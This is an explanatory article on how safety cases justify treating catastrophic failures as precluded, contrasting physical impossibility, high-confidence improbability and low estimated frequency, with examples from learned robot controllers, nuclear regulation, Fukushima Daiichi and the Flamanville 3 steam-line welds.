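# Assuming that a catastrophic failure cannot happen: how safety cases for learned systems justify it

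## What it means to exclude a failure in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment, and now also for machines that learned their behaviour from data. Sometimes they exclude a catastrophic failure, which means they treat it as precluded rather than merely unlikely and leave its consequences out of the rest of the analysis.

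Two imaginary robot arms show how different the grounds for excluding a failure can be. One arm reaches 1.5 metres from a base bolted to the floor, and a concrete wall keeps workers at least 3 metres from the base, so the arm cannot touch a worker whatever its software does. The other arm shares its workspace with people and is long and strong enough to injure them. Its makers trained the controller on camera images until the arm stopped or steered away whenever someone came near, and in a million test approaches it never hit anyone. Both safety cases might include the claim "the arm does not strike a worker". The claim follows from geometry for the short arm, but for the trained arm it is a generalisation from a million trials to everything that may happen on the factory floor.

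### The basic terms

The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for military contractors, defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. BSI's entry *safety case* (2023), in its vocabulary of automated vehicles, uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe", but the difference is small because the ministry defines safe as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable harm. Neither definition requires zero risk, so most of a safety case can concern failures that may well happen.

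A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the arm strikes no worker". Evidence is an observation, measurement or analysis that supports a claim. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the argument as a hierarchy of claims, in which each claim rests on narrower claims or directly on evidence. For the short arm, the narrower claims would be about the length of the arm, the position of the wall and the firmness of the base, and the evidence would be drawings and tape measurements. *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* reproduces a definition from the UK's nuclear regulator, which wants a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without establishing it, for instance that nobody will fit a longer tool to the arm.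 The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record the assumptions behind their risk estimates, so that other people can review and reconstruct them.

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. A failure is a departure of the system from its specified or expected behaviour, and a fault is the cause of a failure, such as a broken part or a design mistake. A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is so large or irreversible that even one occurrence is unacceptable. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time, usually per hour. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a single occasion when it is required to act.

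A learned system is one in which at least one safety-relevant function came from training on data and not from a written specification. Mitigation here means any measure that limits the harm after a failure has occurred, so a padded surface on the trained arm would be mitigation, while the wall in front of the short arm is prevention. The literature uses the word more loosely. The Ministry of Defence applies it to any measure that reduces risk, and puts elimination of the hazard at the top of its list of mitigation strategies, but the narrower sense is more useful for discussing exclusions.

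### Three strengths of claim

Authors can claim with three different strengths that a failure will not happen, and they do not always keep them apart.

The strongest claim is that the failure is physically impossible. Safety guide SSG-88 (2024) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires the designer to show, without relying on active components or operator actions, that the laws of nature make the event impossible. The short arm meets this requirement only because of the wall. If a painted line kept the workers back, the claim would depend on people respecting the line. If a light sensor cut the power whenever someone crossed the line, the claim would depend on the sensor. The IAEA prefers physical impossibility to any other ground, but adds that in practice designers can demonstrate it only in very specific cases.

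A weaker claim is that the failure is extremely unlikely and that the assessor is highly confident of this. The event is physically possible, but there are several independent obstacles to it, and engineers understand each one well enough to explain why it will hold. An arm that could in principle reach the workers might have steel stops on its joints, built with a wide margin of strength, and a separately wired switch that cuts the power before the joints reach the stops. The IAEA looks for adequate margins, independence between the safety provisions, and an engineering analysis that probability figures may support but not replace. Nuclear regulators accept both this kind of claim and physical impossibility as grounds for what they call practical elimination.

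The weakest claim is only that the estimated frequency of the failure lies below some threshold, such as one strike in a million hours. An assessor can get this estimate by counting test results, without knowing why strikes are rare. The IAEA does not accept such a claim alone as grounds for excluding a failure. A designer who has met a probability target must still do the engineering analysis and consider further reasonable safety provisions. In the guide's example, the low probability of an accident that damages the reactor core is no reason to stop considering how to protect the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material inside the plant.

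Strictly, a failure is precluded only if it is physically impossible. Excluding a failure because it is extremely unlikely, or because its estimated frequency is low, is a decision to treat a small chance as zero, and wording can easily obscure that decision. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and regulators want such conditions to be so improbable that they are "not anticipated to occur" in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and derive from it a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A failure condition exactly at that limit would occur, on average, between 0.15 and 1.5 times in the life of the fleet, so the regulators' phrase suggests preclusion even though the limit allows a real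 chance of a crash. Regulators do not rely on the rate alone, and also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure condition.

### What an exclusion removes from the analysis

For an ordinary hazard, engineers work out how it could arise, how likely it is, what harm would follow and what would limit that harm. Each step is another chance to notice a mistake in an earlier one. An engineer who calculates the injury from being hit by a robot arm has to find out how fast the arm moves and where people stand, and may discover that they stand closer than the drawing shows. When engineers exclude a failure, they stop this work early. They don't model the injury, decide how quickly an emergency stop must act or plan the rescue. If the exclusion is wrong, no later step in the analysis will expose the error, and the operators will be unprepared for the failure.

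The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an error at this stage passes through everything that comes after it. Boeing gave the aircraft MCAS, a function that pushes the nose down in certain manoeuvres. John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, recounts in his notes on assurance that Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and an accelerometer reading were high. Boeing later dropped the accelerometer condition. A single faulty angle sensor could then set off MCAS in routine flight, and this appears to have happened before both the Lion Air and the Ethiopian crashes. As far as Rushby could tell, the software met its requirements exactly.

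In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) place the mistake in the early stages of the work, where engineers identify hazards and check that the safety requirements deal with all of them. They add that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the later stage where engineers check that the finished system satisfies its requirements. Verification could not have helped with MCAS because the requirements already omitted the hazard of a single bad sensor. This omission looks more like an oversight than a deliberate exclusion, but the effect is the same for everyone working at later stages.

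### Why safety cases need some exclusions

A safety case has to exclude some failures, because otherwise the analysis would never end. Bloomfield and Rushby take fire as an example. Engineers may try to eliminate the hazard by removing fuel and sources of ignition. If they cannot, they add a fire suppression system and then have to consider how it could fail. A backup would bring its own failures. The engineers repeat the analysis until no important new hazards appear, and they can reach that point only by setting some possibilities aside.

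Standards therefore limit the work. The Ministry of Defence asks contractors to identify hazards and accidents from "all credible causes", which excludes causes that somebody has judged not credible. Nuclear engineers use the design basis, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the worst environmental challenges that the system has to deal with. Anything beyond such a limit needs a separate decision. A meteorite could break the wall between the short arm and the workers, but devoting a chapter to it would make the safety case worse, because reviewers have limited time and should spend more of it on the loose bolt under the base.

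### Probability of failure and confidence in the argument

"Unlikely" can express uncertainty about how often the system will fail or about whether the argument that it cannot fail is correct. With the short arm, the probability of a strike is exactly zero if the argument about its reach is sound. An assessor may still be only 99.9% sure that the argument is sound, since the surveyor may have misread the drawing or a maintenance crew may have fitted a longer gripper. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the exclusion was wrong from the start or has since stopped being true, not the chance of a strike on a given day.

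Rushby, in his notes at SRI, treats the assessor's confidence that a system is free of faults as a subjective probability, and keeps it apart from the chance that the system fails if it does contain a fault. Write *p* for the confidence in fault-freeness, meaning the probability that the system contains no fault able to cause the failure in question. Write *q* for the probability of failure on each demand if such a fault is present. If the demands are independent, then

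probability of surviving *n* demands = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The term *p* covers the case where the system is fault-free and so survives any number of demands. The rest of the formula covers the case where the system is faulty but happens to survive all *n* demands.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose that *p* is 95% and *q* is one in a thousand. The chance of failure on a single demand is then 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. A second system, which the assessor doesn't claim is fault-free but knows to fail once in 20,000 demands, is equally risky on a single demand. Over 10,000 demands, however, the first system has about a 95% chance of surviving without a failure, and the second has about a 61% chance. Over a million demands, the first system's chance is still 95%, while the second's is practically zero. A constant failure rate, however small, eventually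 produces a failure, whereas confidence in fault-freeness sets a minimum chance of survival however long the exposure. This is much of the reason an exclusion is attractive for a system with a long life or many copies.

If an assessor's judgements are well calibrated, one in twenty of the exclusions she holds with 95% confidence is wrong. Doubt about an argument for a very low failure rate can also raise the overall estimate far above that rate. Suppose she has 99% confidence in an argument for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and thinks the rate could be 10⁻⁵ if the argument is mistaken. Her overall estimate should be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the rate in the safety case. A reviewer who sees 10⁻⁹ in a safety case therefore also needs to know how sure its authors are of the argument for that figure.

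### Why learned systems make exclusion harder

An assessor becomes confident that conventional software is free of faults largely by reading. She traces a written requirement through the design and into the code, looking for mismatches. With a learned component, she has much less to read. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the specification of such a component is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. In the gaps, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that is, that an input between two training examples should produce a response between the two correct responses. The makers of the trained arm may have thousands of pictures of workers standing, kneeling and bending, but they have to assume what the controller will do about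 someone crawling under a grey tarpaulin.

Looking inside the controller does not rule out the failure either. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers arrive at learned behaviour by experiment, and that its internal workings cannot be understood in the detail that assurance normally relies on. The Ministry of Defence warns contractors that they might not be able to trace safety requirements through to the implementation when a system contains machine learning, and tells them to supply alternative arguments. This opacity matters because a system can learn to rely on cues that nobody intended. The National Academies describe an image classifier, built to tell bears from dogs, that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A controller that had learned to avoid reflective vests instead of people would pass all of its million trials if everyone in them wore a vest.

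Formal proof could in principle cover cases that no one has tested, but according to the National Academies, existing methods do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Testing by itself yields an estimated frequency of failure, which is the weakest of the three grounds for an exclusion. The estimate is also least reliable for rare events, and most catastrophic failures are rare. The academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Engineers cannot check some of these assumptions before the system is in use, such as the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that matter.

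Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that strong assurance that learned components are free of faults is currently infeasible, a judgement that proponents of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to overturn. A safety case for a learned system can still claim that a failure is physically impossible, but something other than the learned component has to make it so. If engineers moved the trained controller onto the short arm, the failure would still be excluded, because no output of the controller can make the arm longer.

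## How nuclear regulation excludes accidents

Nuclear regulators have written detailed rules on which accidents a safety case may leave out. They follow three practices that outsiders easily confuse:

- A designer may leave an accident out of the plant's design basis because it is rare. The designer often still has to analyse it elsewhere in the case.
- A designer must "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that would release a great deal of radioactive material, or release it before people nearby could protect themselves.
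- A designer may assume that one particular component, such as the steel vessel around the reactor core, will not break, because of how well its makers built it and how closely the operators watch it.

Evidence that justifies one way of excluding an accident does not justify another. A low estimated frequency can take an accident out of the design basis, but it is not enough to show that a large release has been "practically eliminated". The argument that a pressure vessel will not burst uses almost no failure statistics.

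### Leaving rare accidents out of the design basis

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators judged a proposed reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they thought could happen. The US siting rule of 1962 required applicants to assume a release at least as hazardous as that from any accident "considered credible". This standard set what the plant had to withstand, but it also implied that nothing worse would happen. Anyone who described a worse accident was therefore disputing what regulators found credible, although the useful question was whether the plant needed more equipment.

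The later term, design basis accident, refers only to what a plant is designed to withstand, not to the worst that can happen. Similarly, an engineer who designs a floor for ten tonnes does not claim that nobody will ever put eleven tonnes on it. The IAEA has designers use design basis accidents to set the performance of the safety systems. The plant must come through each one with minor radiological consequences or none, and without any need to evacuate or shelter people nearby. Each accident starts from a single event, such as a pipe break, that is typically expected less than once per 100 years of reactor operation.

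Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives explicit frequencies for the boundary. Its inspectors currently work from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which ONR revised in January 2020. A successor, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), went out to consultation as a draft in July 2026. The announcement, ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version. The draft has these cut-offs:

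| Event | Frequency below which it may stay outside the design basis analysis |
|---|---|
| Fault inside the plant | about 10⁻⁵ per year, best estimate |
| Internal or man-made hazard, such as a fire or an aircraft crash | about 10⁻⁵ per year, best estimate |
| Natural hazard, such as a flood or an earthquake | a value between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per year, with suitable conservatism |
| Sequence that combines a fault with failures of safety measures | typically 10⁻⁷ per year at a high-hazard plant |

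A frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year means once in 100,000 years on average. For natural hazards, the edition now in use sets the limit at 10⁻⁴ per year on conservative assumptions, while the draft gives a range. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) presents the new hazard principles as more flexible. When there is too little data to estimate a hazard's frequency well, the draft also lets the designer define a "surrogate maximum credible event" to choose a load. The draft keeps the old phrase only for this purpose.

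A fault may also stay outside the design basis because its consequences are small. ONR measures these as the radiation dose a person would receive if no safety measure worked. For someone off the site, the limit is 1 millisievert for faults expected more often than once in 1,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for those expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. For comparison, most people receive between two and three millisieverts a year from natural sources.

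A numerical cut-off gives people a reason to divide a problem until each part falls below it. Suppose a pipe fault has a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. A designer who listed it as four faults, one for each section of pipe, would have four entries of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, all below the cut-off. ONR says designers should not subdivide similar events to avoid the requirements. Designers may group events that rely on the same safety measures, but then they have to add the frequencies.

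The analysis of accidents within the design basis is deliberately pessimistic. The designer assumes the worst single failure in the safety measures, the worst combination of equipment outages that the maintenance rules permit, and the worst starting state that the operating rules permit. The designer cannot count on ordinary equipment to help, and must assume that it fails if its failure could make the accident worse.

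Accidents outside the design basis are analysed less strictly. Suppose a designer builds a sea wall to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years. A flood expected once in 50,000 years is outside the design basis, but ONR still wants to know at what water level the plant would lose its safety functions, and whether a few extra centimetres would turn a safe plant into a disaster. Engineers call such an abrupt change a cliff edge. The designer also has to look for reasonably practicable improvements, which might be as cheap as moving a switchboard upstairs.

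### From "beyond design basis" to design extension conditions

Until 2012, international standards called such accidents "beyond design basis". Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski recount in *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases* that the IAEA's design standard of that year reclassified many of them as design extension conditions and required designers to provide dedicated equipment for them. This equipment must work in the heat, steam and radiation of a severe accident, but it does not have to meet all the rules for ordinary safety systems, such as the rule that a system must still work after any single failure within it.

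Some design extension conditions leave the fuel largely intact, such as a station blackout, in which the plant loses its outside power and its main emergency supply, or a disturbance after which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. For these cases, the IAEA accepts realistic calculations instead of pessimistic ones, and equipment of a lower safety class. Other design extension conditions involve a melted core, which the containment must withstand however improbable the melting is.

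The boundaries vary between countries, and some regulators treat a very rare single event as a design basis accident while others treat it as a design extension condition. For older plants, the label can depend on equipment instead of frequency. The IAEA counts a station blackout at an existing plant as a design extension condition only if the original design included a way to cope with it, such as an alternative power source that could take over in time. Without such a provision, the same blackout is beyond the plant's design basis. A reader of a safety case therefore cannot tell from the words "beyond design basis" whether an accident is rare or whether the plant could survive it.

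An estimated frequency of one in ten million per year is also not enough to exclude an accident from analysis. ONR says designers should not dismiss severe accident sequences on frequency alone, because the earlier analysis may be wrong or incomplete, the initiating event may be more severe than anyone assumed, or a safety measure may fail in a way nobody predicted.

### Practical elimination

Modro and colleagues trace the term "practical elimination" to a report that an IAEA advisory group published in 1999. In 2004 an IAEA guide on containments listed phenomena that designers of new plants should eliminate, and in 2012 the IAEA's design standard made practical elimination a requirement. Designers still had no specific guidance on how to demonstrate it when Modro and colleagues wrote in 2017. The IAEA published that guidance as SSG-88 in 2024.

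Practical elimination applies only to accident sequences that would lead to an early or large radioactive release and that no reasonably practicable measure could mitigate. The IAEA calls a release early if people outside the plant would need protection but would probably not get it in time. It calls a release large if protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough. The IAEA sets no numerical threshold for either, and countries use different ones.

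Whether designers plan for an accident or eliminate it depends on whether anyone could manage it. Engineers can design a reactor's containment to hold a melted core, so core melting is a design extension condition. Used fuel, however, sits in a pool of water, often in a building without a containment. If the water drained away and the fuel overheated, the plant could not prevent a large release. The IAEA therefore wants designers to eliminate serious fuel damage in the pool instead of planning for it as a postulated accident. It asks for the same even when the pool is inside the containment, because the melted fuel could produce a lot of hydrogen and penetrate the pool's lining.

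#### Finding and grouping the sequences

The demonstration begins with a search from two directions. Designers start from physical phenomena that could defeat the containment and ask how each could arise. They also go through every sequence that could lead to a severe accident and ask what it would do to the containment. The search covers all operating modes, including refuelling, when the containment may be open, and every building that holds nuclear fuel. The result is a long list, which designers condense into a few representative cases. The IAEA suggests five groups:

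- failures that damage the core at once and the containment soon afterwards, such as a burst pressure vessel or a runaway chain reaction
- violent events that break the containment early in a severe accident, such as a steam explosion or a hydrogen explosion
- processes that break it late, such as a molten core eating through the concrete floor
- routes around the containment, such as a broken pipe that leads outside or a hatch that nobody can close in time
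- serious damage to the fuel in the storage pool.

An accident can be taken off this list if designers show that they can manage it. For example, some plants have a core catcher, a structure under the reactor vessel that collects and cools molten fuel. If designers show that the core catcher is effective and reliable, they may treat melt-through as an accident to mitigate rather than eliminate.

#### Choosing the safety provisions

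Next, designers decide what will prevent each remaining case. They consider proven technology, experience from past accidents, margins for uncertainty and the drawbacks of each measure, such as the risk that a valve opens when it should not. If they had several options, they record why they chose the one they did.

The IAEA wants few measures that need an operator to act. For each one, it wants an assessment of the information in the control room, the quality of the procedures, the operators' training, the conditions where they have to act and the time available. Periodic tests and inspections have to catch mistakes made long before the accident, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. Anything a safety provision depends on, such as its power supply, has to be as reliable as the provision itself, unless the provision can work without it.

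#### Showing that the sequence is physically impossible

Designers then have to show that each accident sequence is physically impossible, as with the short robot arm, and that this doesn't depend on active equipment or human action. If they can't, they have to show that the sequence is extremely unlikely.

The same accident can require different arguments in different reactors. In a pressurised water reactor, a core that melted under high pressure could spray molten material into the containment and heat it violently. To prevent this, designers install valves that operators open to release the pressure first. Because the argument depends on valves and people, designers can claim only that the accident is extremely unlikely. They have to show by analysis that the pressure would fall far enough before the melt escaped, and that the valves and operators are reliable. In a pressurised heavy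 water reactor, the fuel sits in separate pressure tubes, which fail quickly when the fuel gets very hot, so the pressure drops before much of the core can melt. Nobody has to act and no device has to switch on, and the IAEA classes the accident as physically impossible.

Even these arguments depend on facts about the plant. In many reactors the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, which prevents a runaway, but only if the core has the composition that the designers assumed. A slug of water without boron, which absorbs neutrons, could in principle cause a sudden rise in power. Designers can exclude this by establishing the most unborated water that could enter the core and showing that it is too little to cause such a rise.

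The IAEA applies the category of physical impossibility even more loosely to steam explosions, which can occur when molten fuel falls into water. It concedes that nobody can fully rule them out for every core melt. It prefers designs that keep the melt away from water, but in some boiling water reactors the melt would fall into a pool in every severe accident. For those reactors, the IAEA wants proof, from the physics of each scenario, that an explosion strong enough to damage the containment is impossible. Such a proof depends on models of how melt, water and steam interact, which the IAEA itself calls a complex technical issue. An assessor should be less confident in it than in an argument from volumes or distances, although both count as physical impossibility.

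#### Showing that the sequence is extremely unlikely

For most accident sequences, designers have to argue that the accident is extremely unlikely, using probabilities only to support the engineering argument. Severe accidents are often too complicated for anyone to quantify every uncertainty, so the IAEA asks for sensitivity analyses, in which designers vary their assumptions and check that the conclusion still holds.

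Modro and colleagues show that a numerical target would settle little. A 2016 IAEA report stated that designs with the latest technology could keep the frequency of early and large releases from internal causes below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Modro and colleagues remark that this may seem too high to count as elimination, and that regulators had not agreed on a figure. At exactly that frequency, a fleet of 400 reactors running for 60 years would have about a 2.4% chance of at least one such release. Whether that risk is acceptable is both a technical and a political question. The estimated frequency would also cover only the failures included in the model.

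If designers do use a target, they have to add up the frequencies of all the sequences they claim to have eliminated. Twenty sequences at 10⁻⁷ per year may each look negligible, but together they come to 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice a target of 10⁻⁶. A safety case that excludes failures one at a time, without keeping a running total, can exceed its own limit unnoticed.

The safety analysis report must record how the designers found the accident sequences, what prevents each one and which analyses support the claim. Operators may have to maintain certain measures throughout the plant's life to keep the assumptions true. Emergency planning is still necessary, even for the eliminated sequences.

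### The argument that the pressure vessel will not break

A reactor pressure vessel holds the core and its cooling water. If the vessel burst, nothing could keep water around the fuel, and the pressure wave or flying debris might break the containment as well. Safety systems cannot cope with such a failure, so the safety case has to depend entirely on the argument that the vessel will stay intact.

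The IAEA includes the vessel among its examples of practical elimination, but notes that some countries use other terms, such as "incredibility of failure" and "break preclusion". Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, a series of largely independent layers of protection that run from sound design and construction, through control systems, safety systems and severe accident measures, to emergency response outside the plant. ONR's general principle on practical elimination calls for suitable measures in the first four layers whenever a sequence is not physically impossible. The argument for the vessel is unusual because all the protection has to come from the first layer. ONR therefore lets designers, under a separate provision, leave a component's failure out of the design basis analysis if they have made specific arguments for its prevention.

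Because no other layer can help, the evidence for the first one has to be very strong. For each large component of the cooling system, the IAEA asks for:

- the most suitable materials
- metal that is as free of defects as possible
- metal that can tolerate the defects it does have
- knowledge of the mechanisms by which defects grow
- design and operation that limit the known causes of damage, such as repeated heating and cooling, corrosion, radiation that makes steel brittle, sudden cooling under pressure, and excess pressure
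- continuous leak detection while the system is under pressure
- effective inspection, surveillance and control of the water chemistry, from manufacture until the end of the component's life.

Designers also have to rigorously follow established technical standards for pressure vessels and show that the component would survive the most demanding situations.

The items work together. A vessel breaks only if it contains a crack, the crack grows, and nobody finds it before it reaches a critical size. A simple formula from fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks spread, shows why engineers need several kinds of evidence at once. Leaving out a factor for the shape of the crack, the critical depth is

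*a* = (1/π)(*K*/σ)²

where *K* is the toughness of the steel, its resistance to the spread of a crack, and σ is the stress that pulls the crack open. Take a toughness of 150 MPa√m and a stress of 200 MPa, both invented but plausible. The critical depth is then about 18 centimetres, nearly the full thickness of a typical vessel wall. If radiation reduced the toughness to 50 MPa√m, the critical depth would fall to about 2 centimetres. An inspection that reliably found cracks of 3 centimetres would be ample for the new vessel and useless for the old one. The inspection results therefore mean little unless the operators also know how the steel has aged.

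Experience alone could never support such a claim. If 20,000 vessel-years had passed without a break, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, far too high for an exclusion. The IAEA allows a probabilistic calculation to supplement the argument, but does not want the calculation restricted to fault trees or to failure rates from past disasters. Designers can use probabilistic fracture mechanics, which uses data such as measured toughness and the stresses left by welding to calculate how likely a crack is to reach its critical size.

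In terms of the earlier formula for *p* and *q*, the makers of the vessel argue for a high *p*. They aim to convince the assessor that the vessel contains no defect that could break it, and that none will develop undetected. They can argue this because metallurgists know how steel cracks, how fast cracks grow and how they show up on inspection instruments. The makers of the trained robot arm have no comparable knowledge of how a learned controller goes wrong.

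The form of these requirements may change. ONR reports that its 2026 draft has fewer principles on what it calls "highest reliability" components, such as the vessel, and that these principles are now closer to international standards.

### Excluding a pipe break for one purpose only

Regulators can also grant an exclusion for only one part of the analysis. The clearest example, from the United States, concerns the large pipes that carry cooling water to and from the reactor.

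If such a pipe broke suddenly, the reactor would lose cooling water, and the escaping jet could throw the broken pipe about and wreck nearby equipment. American designers originally had to protect against both. They surrounded pipes with massive steel restraints to stop them from whipping around if they broke, but the restraints made inspection harder and slower, which exposed workers to more radiation.

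In 1986 and 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended its General Design Criterion 4, a rule on the conditions that safety equipment must withstand. Under the amended rule, designers may exclude the dynamic effects of a pipe rupture, such as whipping pipes and jets, from the design basis if an analysis approved by the commission shows that the probability of a rupture is extremely low.

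The usual analysis is called leak-before-break. A crack in a tough pipe tends to grow through the wall and leak long before it is big enough to break the pipe, so operators have time to notice the leak and shut the reactor down. Under the NRC's guidance, the analyst imagines a crack right through the wall that leaks ten times as fast as the smallest leak the detectors can find. If they can find a leak of 4 litres per minute, the imagined crack leaks 40 litres per minute. The analyst then calculates how long a crack would have to be to break the pipe under normal loads plus those of a severe earthquake. This critical crack must be at least twice as long as the leaking one.

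The analyst first has to rule out mechanisms that could break the pipe without a useful warning. Stress corrosion, for example, can produce a long crack that leaks very little, and water hammer, a sudden surge of pressure, can overload a pipe at once. A pipe prone to either does not qualify, because the calculation is only valid for cracks that behave as the analyst assumed.

Even when a pipe qualifies, designers can exclude only the dynamic effects of a break, for example when they design pipe restraints. They still have to assume the break when they size the containment and the emergency cooling system, and when they test whether equipment can withstand hot steam. A separate NRC rule requires emergency cooling for breaks up to a complete severance of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. Excluding a break for one purpose and assuming it for others is consistent, because if the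 leak-before-break analysis were wrong, some equipment would be exposed to a whipping pipe, but the plant would still have a cooling system designed for the lost water.

The NRC has also considered relaxing the cooling rule. Proposals in 2005 and 2009 would have removed breaks above a certain size from the design basis. Plants would still have had to cope with these breaks, but designers could have used more realistic assumptions, much as they do for design extension conditions. The NRC abandoned the change in 2016. The rules described here are those that applied in May 2025, when an executive order directed the commission to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules by November 2026.

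## Nuclear exclusions that later came into doubt

Operators and regulators have sometimes had to reconsider exclusions they had accepted. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan excluded any tsunami higher than about three metres. The safety case for Flamanville 3 in France excluded a break in the main steam pipes, and those for Doel 3 and Tihange 2 in Belgium excluded a burst pressure vessel. Of these events, only the tsunami happened.

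### Fukushima Daiichi

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi prepared for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the height that the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture. According to the IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, nobody had records of tsunami levels at the site itself or evidence of earthquakes in the sea just off it. This lack of data was treated as support for the low figure. Engineers in other countries commonly made up for short records by assuming an earthquake stronger than any on record and placing it as close to the site as possible. The earthquake assessment for the first two reactors included no such margin.

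Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible. Earthquakes of about that size had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings, shortly before the first reactor received its construction licence.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. Its model included no tsunami-generating earthquake along the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite the Fukushima Daiichi plant, so everyone who used the method inherited that exclusion. In 2009 TEPCO, the plant's operator, used new seafloor and tidal data to estimate a maximum height of 6.1 metres. It raised the motors of some cooling pumps but did not protect the emergency diesel generators from flooding. At about the same time, TEPCO tried a different model that allowed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. This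 produced a tsunami height of around 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings.

TEPCO and NISA, then the regulator, decided that the question needed more study. TEPCO and other utilities asked the civil engineers to review the models, and the review was still going on in March 2011. TEPCO took no interim measures to address the higher estimate, and NISA did not press it to act.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of about that height over the site. The shaking was also stronger than the designers had assumed, but the plant had generous margins against earthquakes, and its safety equipment suffered no notable damage. The plant had no such margin against flooding, and the water knocked out the emergency power supply, nearly all the power for instruments and controls, and the seawater cooling. The first three layers of defence in depth therefore failed together,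 and the severe accident measures in the fourth layer depended on the same instruments and power. TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover a loss of power at several reactors at once, and the operators had never practised for one. Three reactor cores melted and their containments failed. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres, and four years later many people still could not live at home.

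An IAEA mission to Japan after the accident found that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, and its rules came into force the next year. Operators now have to re-evaluate earthquake and tsunami hazards, prevent a common cause from disabling all safety functions at once, and prepare for damage to the core and the containment.

The IAEA concluded that historical records are not enough to set the design level for natural hazards, and that operators should act promptly on new estimates. TEPCO could have protected its generators without first settling the seismology. Putting them in watertight rooms or on higher ground would have been a sensible precaution even if the 15-metre wave had been only a possibility.

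### Flamanville 3

The main steam lines of a reactor carry steam from the steam generators to the turbine. EDF, which was building Flamanville 3, chose to exclude a break in these pipes by making them to an unusually high quality, an approach called break preclusion. Designers have no alternative to exclusion for the reactor vessel, but EDF could have designed for a steam line break instead. A 2007 government decree made the exclusion a condition of building the reactor.

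ASN's *Deviations affecting the welds on the main steam lines* (2019), a technical notice from the French nuclear regulator, describes how the builders failed to achieve that quality. EDF and its manufacturer, Framatome, had set stricter requirements for the welds than the usual French manufacturing code. The requirements were realistic, since welders had met similar ones on earlier French reactors and on reactors of the same type abroad. But Framatome never passed them on to the supplier that made the pipes, so the supplier worked to the ordinary code. The welds did not meet even that code. The filler metal was unsuitable, the trials of the welding procedure were incomplete, and errors in the acceptance tests overstated the metal's quality.

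When ONR assessed the UK ABWR, a reactor that Hitachi-GE proposed to build in Britain, it too expected more than compliance with a design code to justify discounting the failure of any component. In a later assessment, ONR checked that the argument against fracture matched what inspectors would be able to detect.

Engineers can measure a weld's toughness directly only by destroying it, so they make extra welds, called control assemblies, under the same conditions as the real ones and break those instead. At Flamanville the control assemblies came late and were made under different conditions, so they were poor evidence about the real welds, much as pictures from another factory would be poor evidence about the trained robot arm. Their toughness also varied widely between tests, and it was below the level that break preclusion required and sometimes below that of the ordinary code. Tests also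 showed that the metal was becoming brittle with age, to a degree that nobody could explain.

Eight of the welds caused the most trouble because they sit between the two walls of the containment, where workers can hardly reach them. In December 2018 EDF proposed to leave these welds as they were and rely on tests of their properties and, as ASN later reported, closer monitoring in service. The regulator's advisers disagreed. *Nuclear Engineering International* reported that IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, wanted EDF to repair the welds instead of trying to justify them. A committee of experts on pressure equipment, whose opinion ASN published, said EDF could either repair the welds or give up the exclusion and modify the reactor so that the safety case covered a break.

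In June 2019 EDF suggested a compromise in which it would start the reactor in 2020 and repair the welds in 2024. The regulator, ASN, replied to both proposals in a letter to EDF's chairman, *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor* (2019). ASN no longer considered a break highly improbable, because the welds had so many serious deviations. Break preclusion depends on controlling how a component is made. Without that control, a few good test results do not show that all eight welds are equally good.

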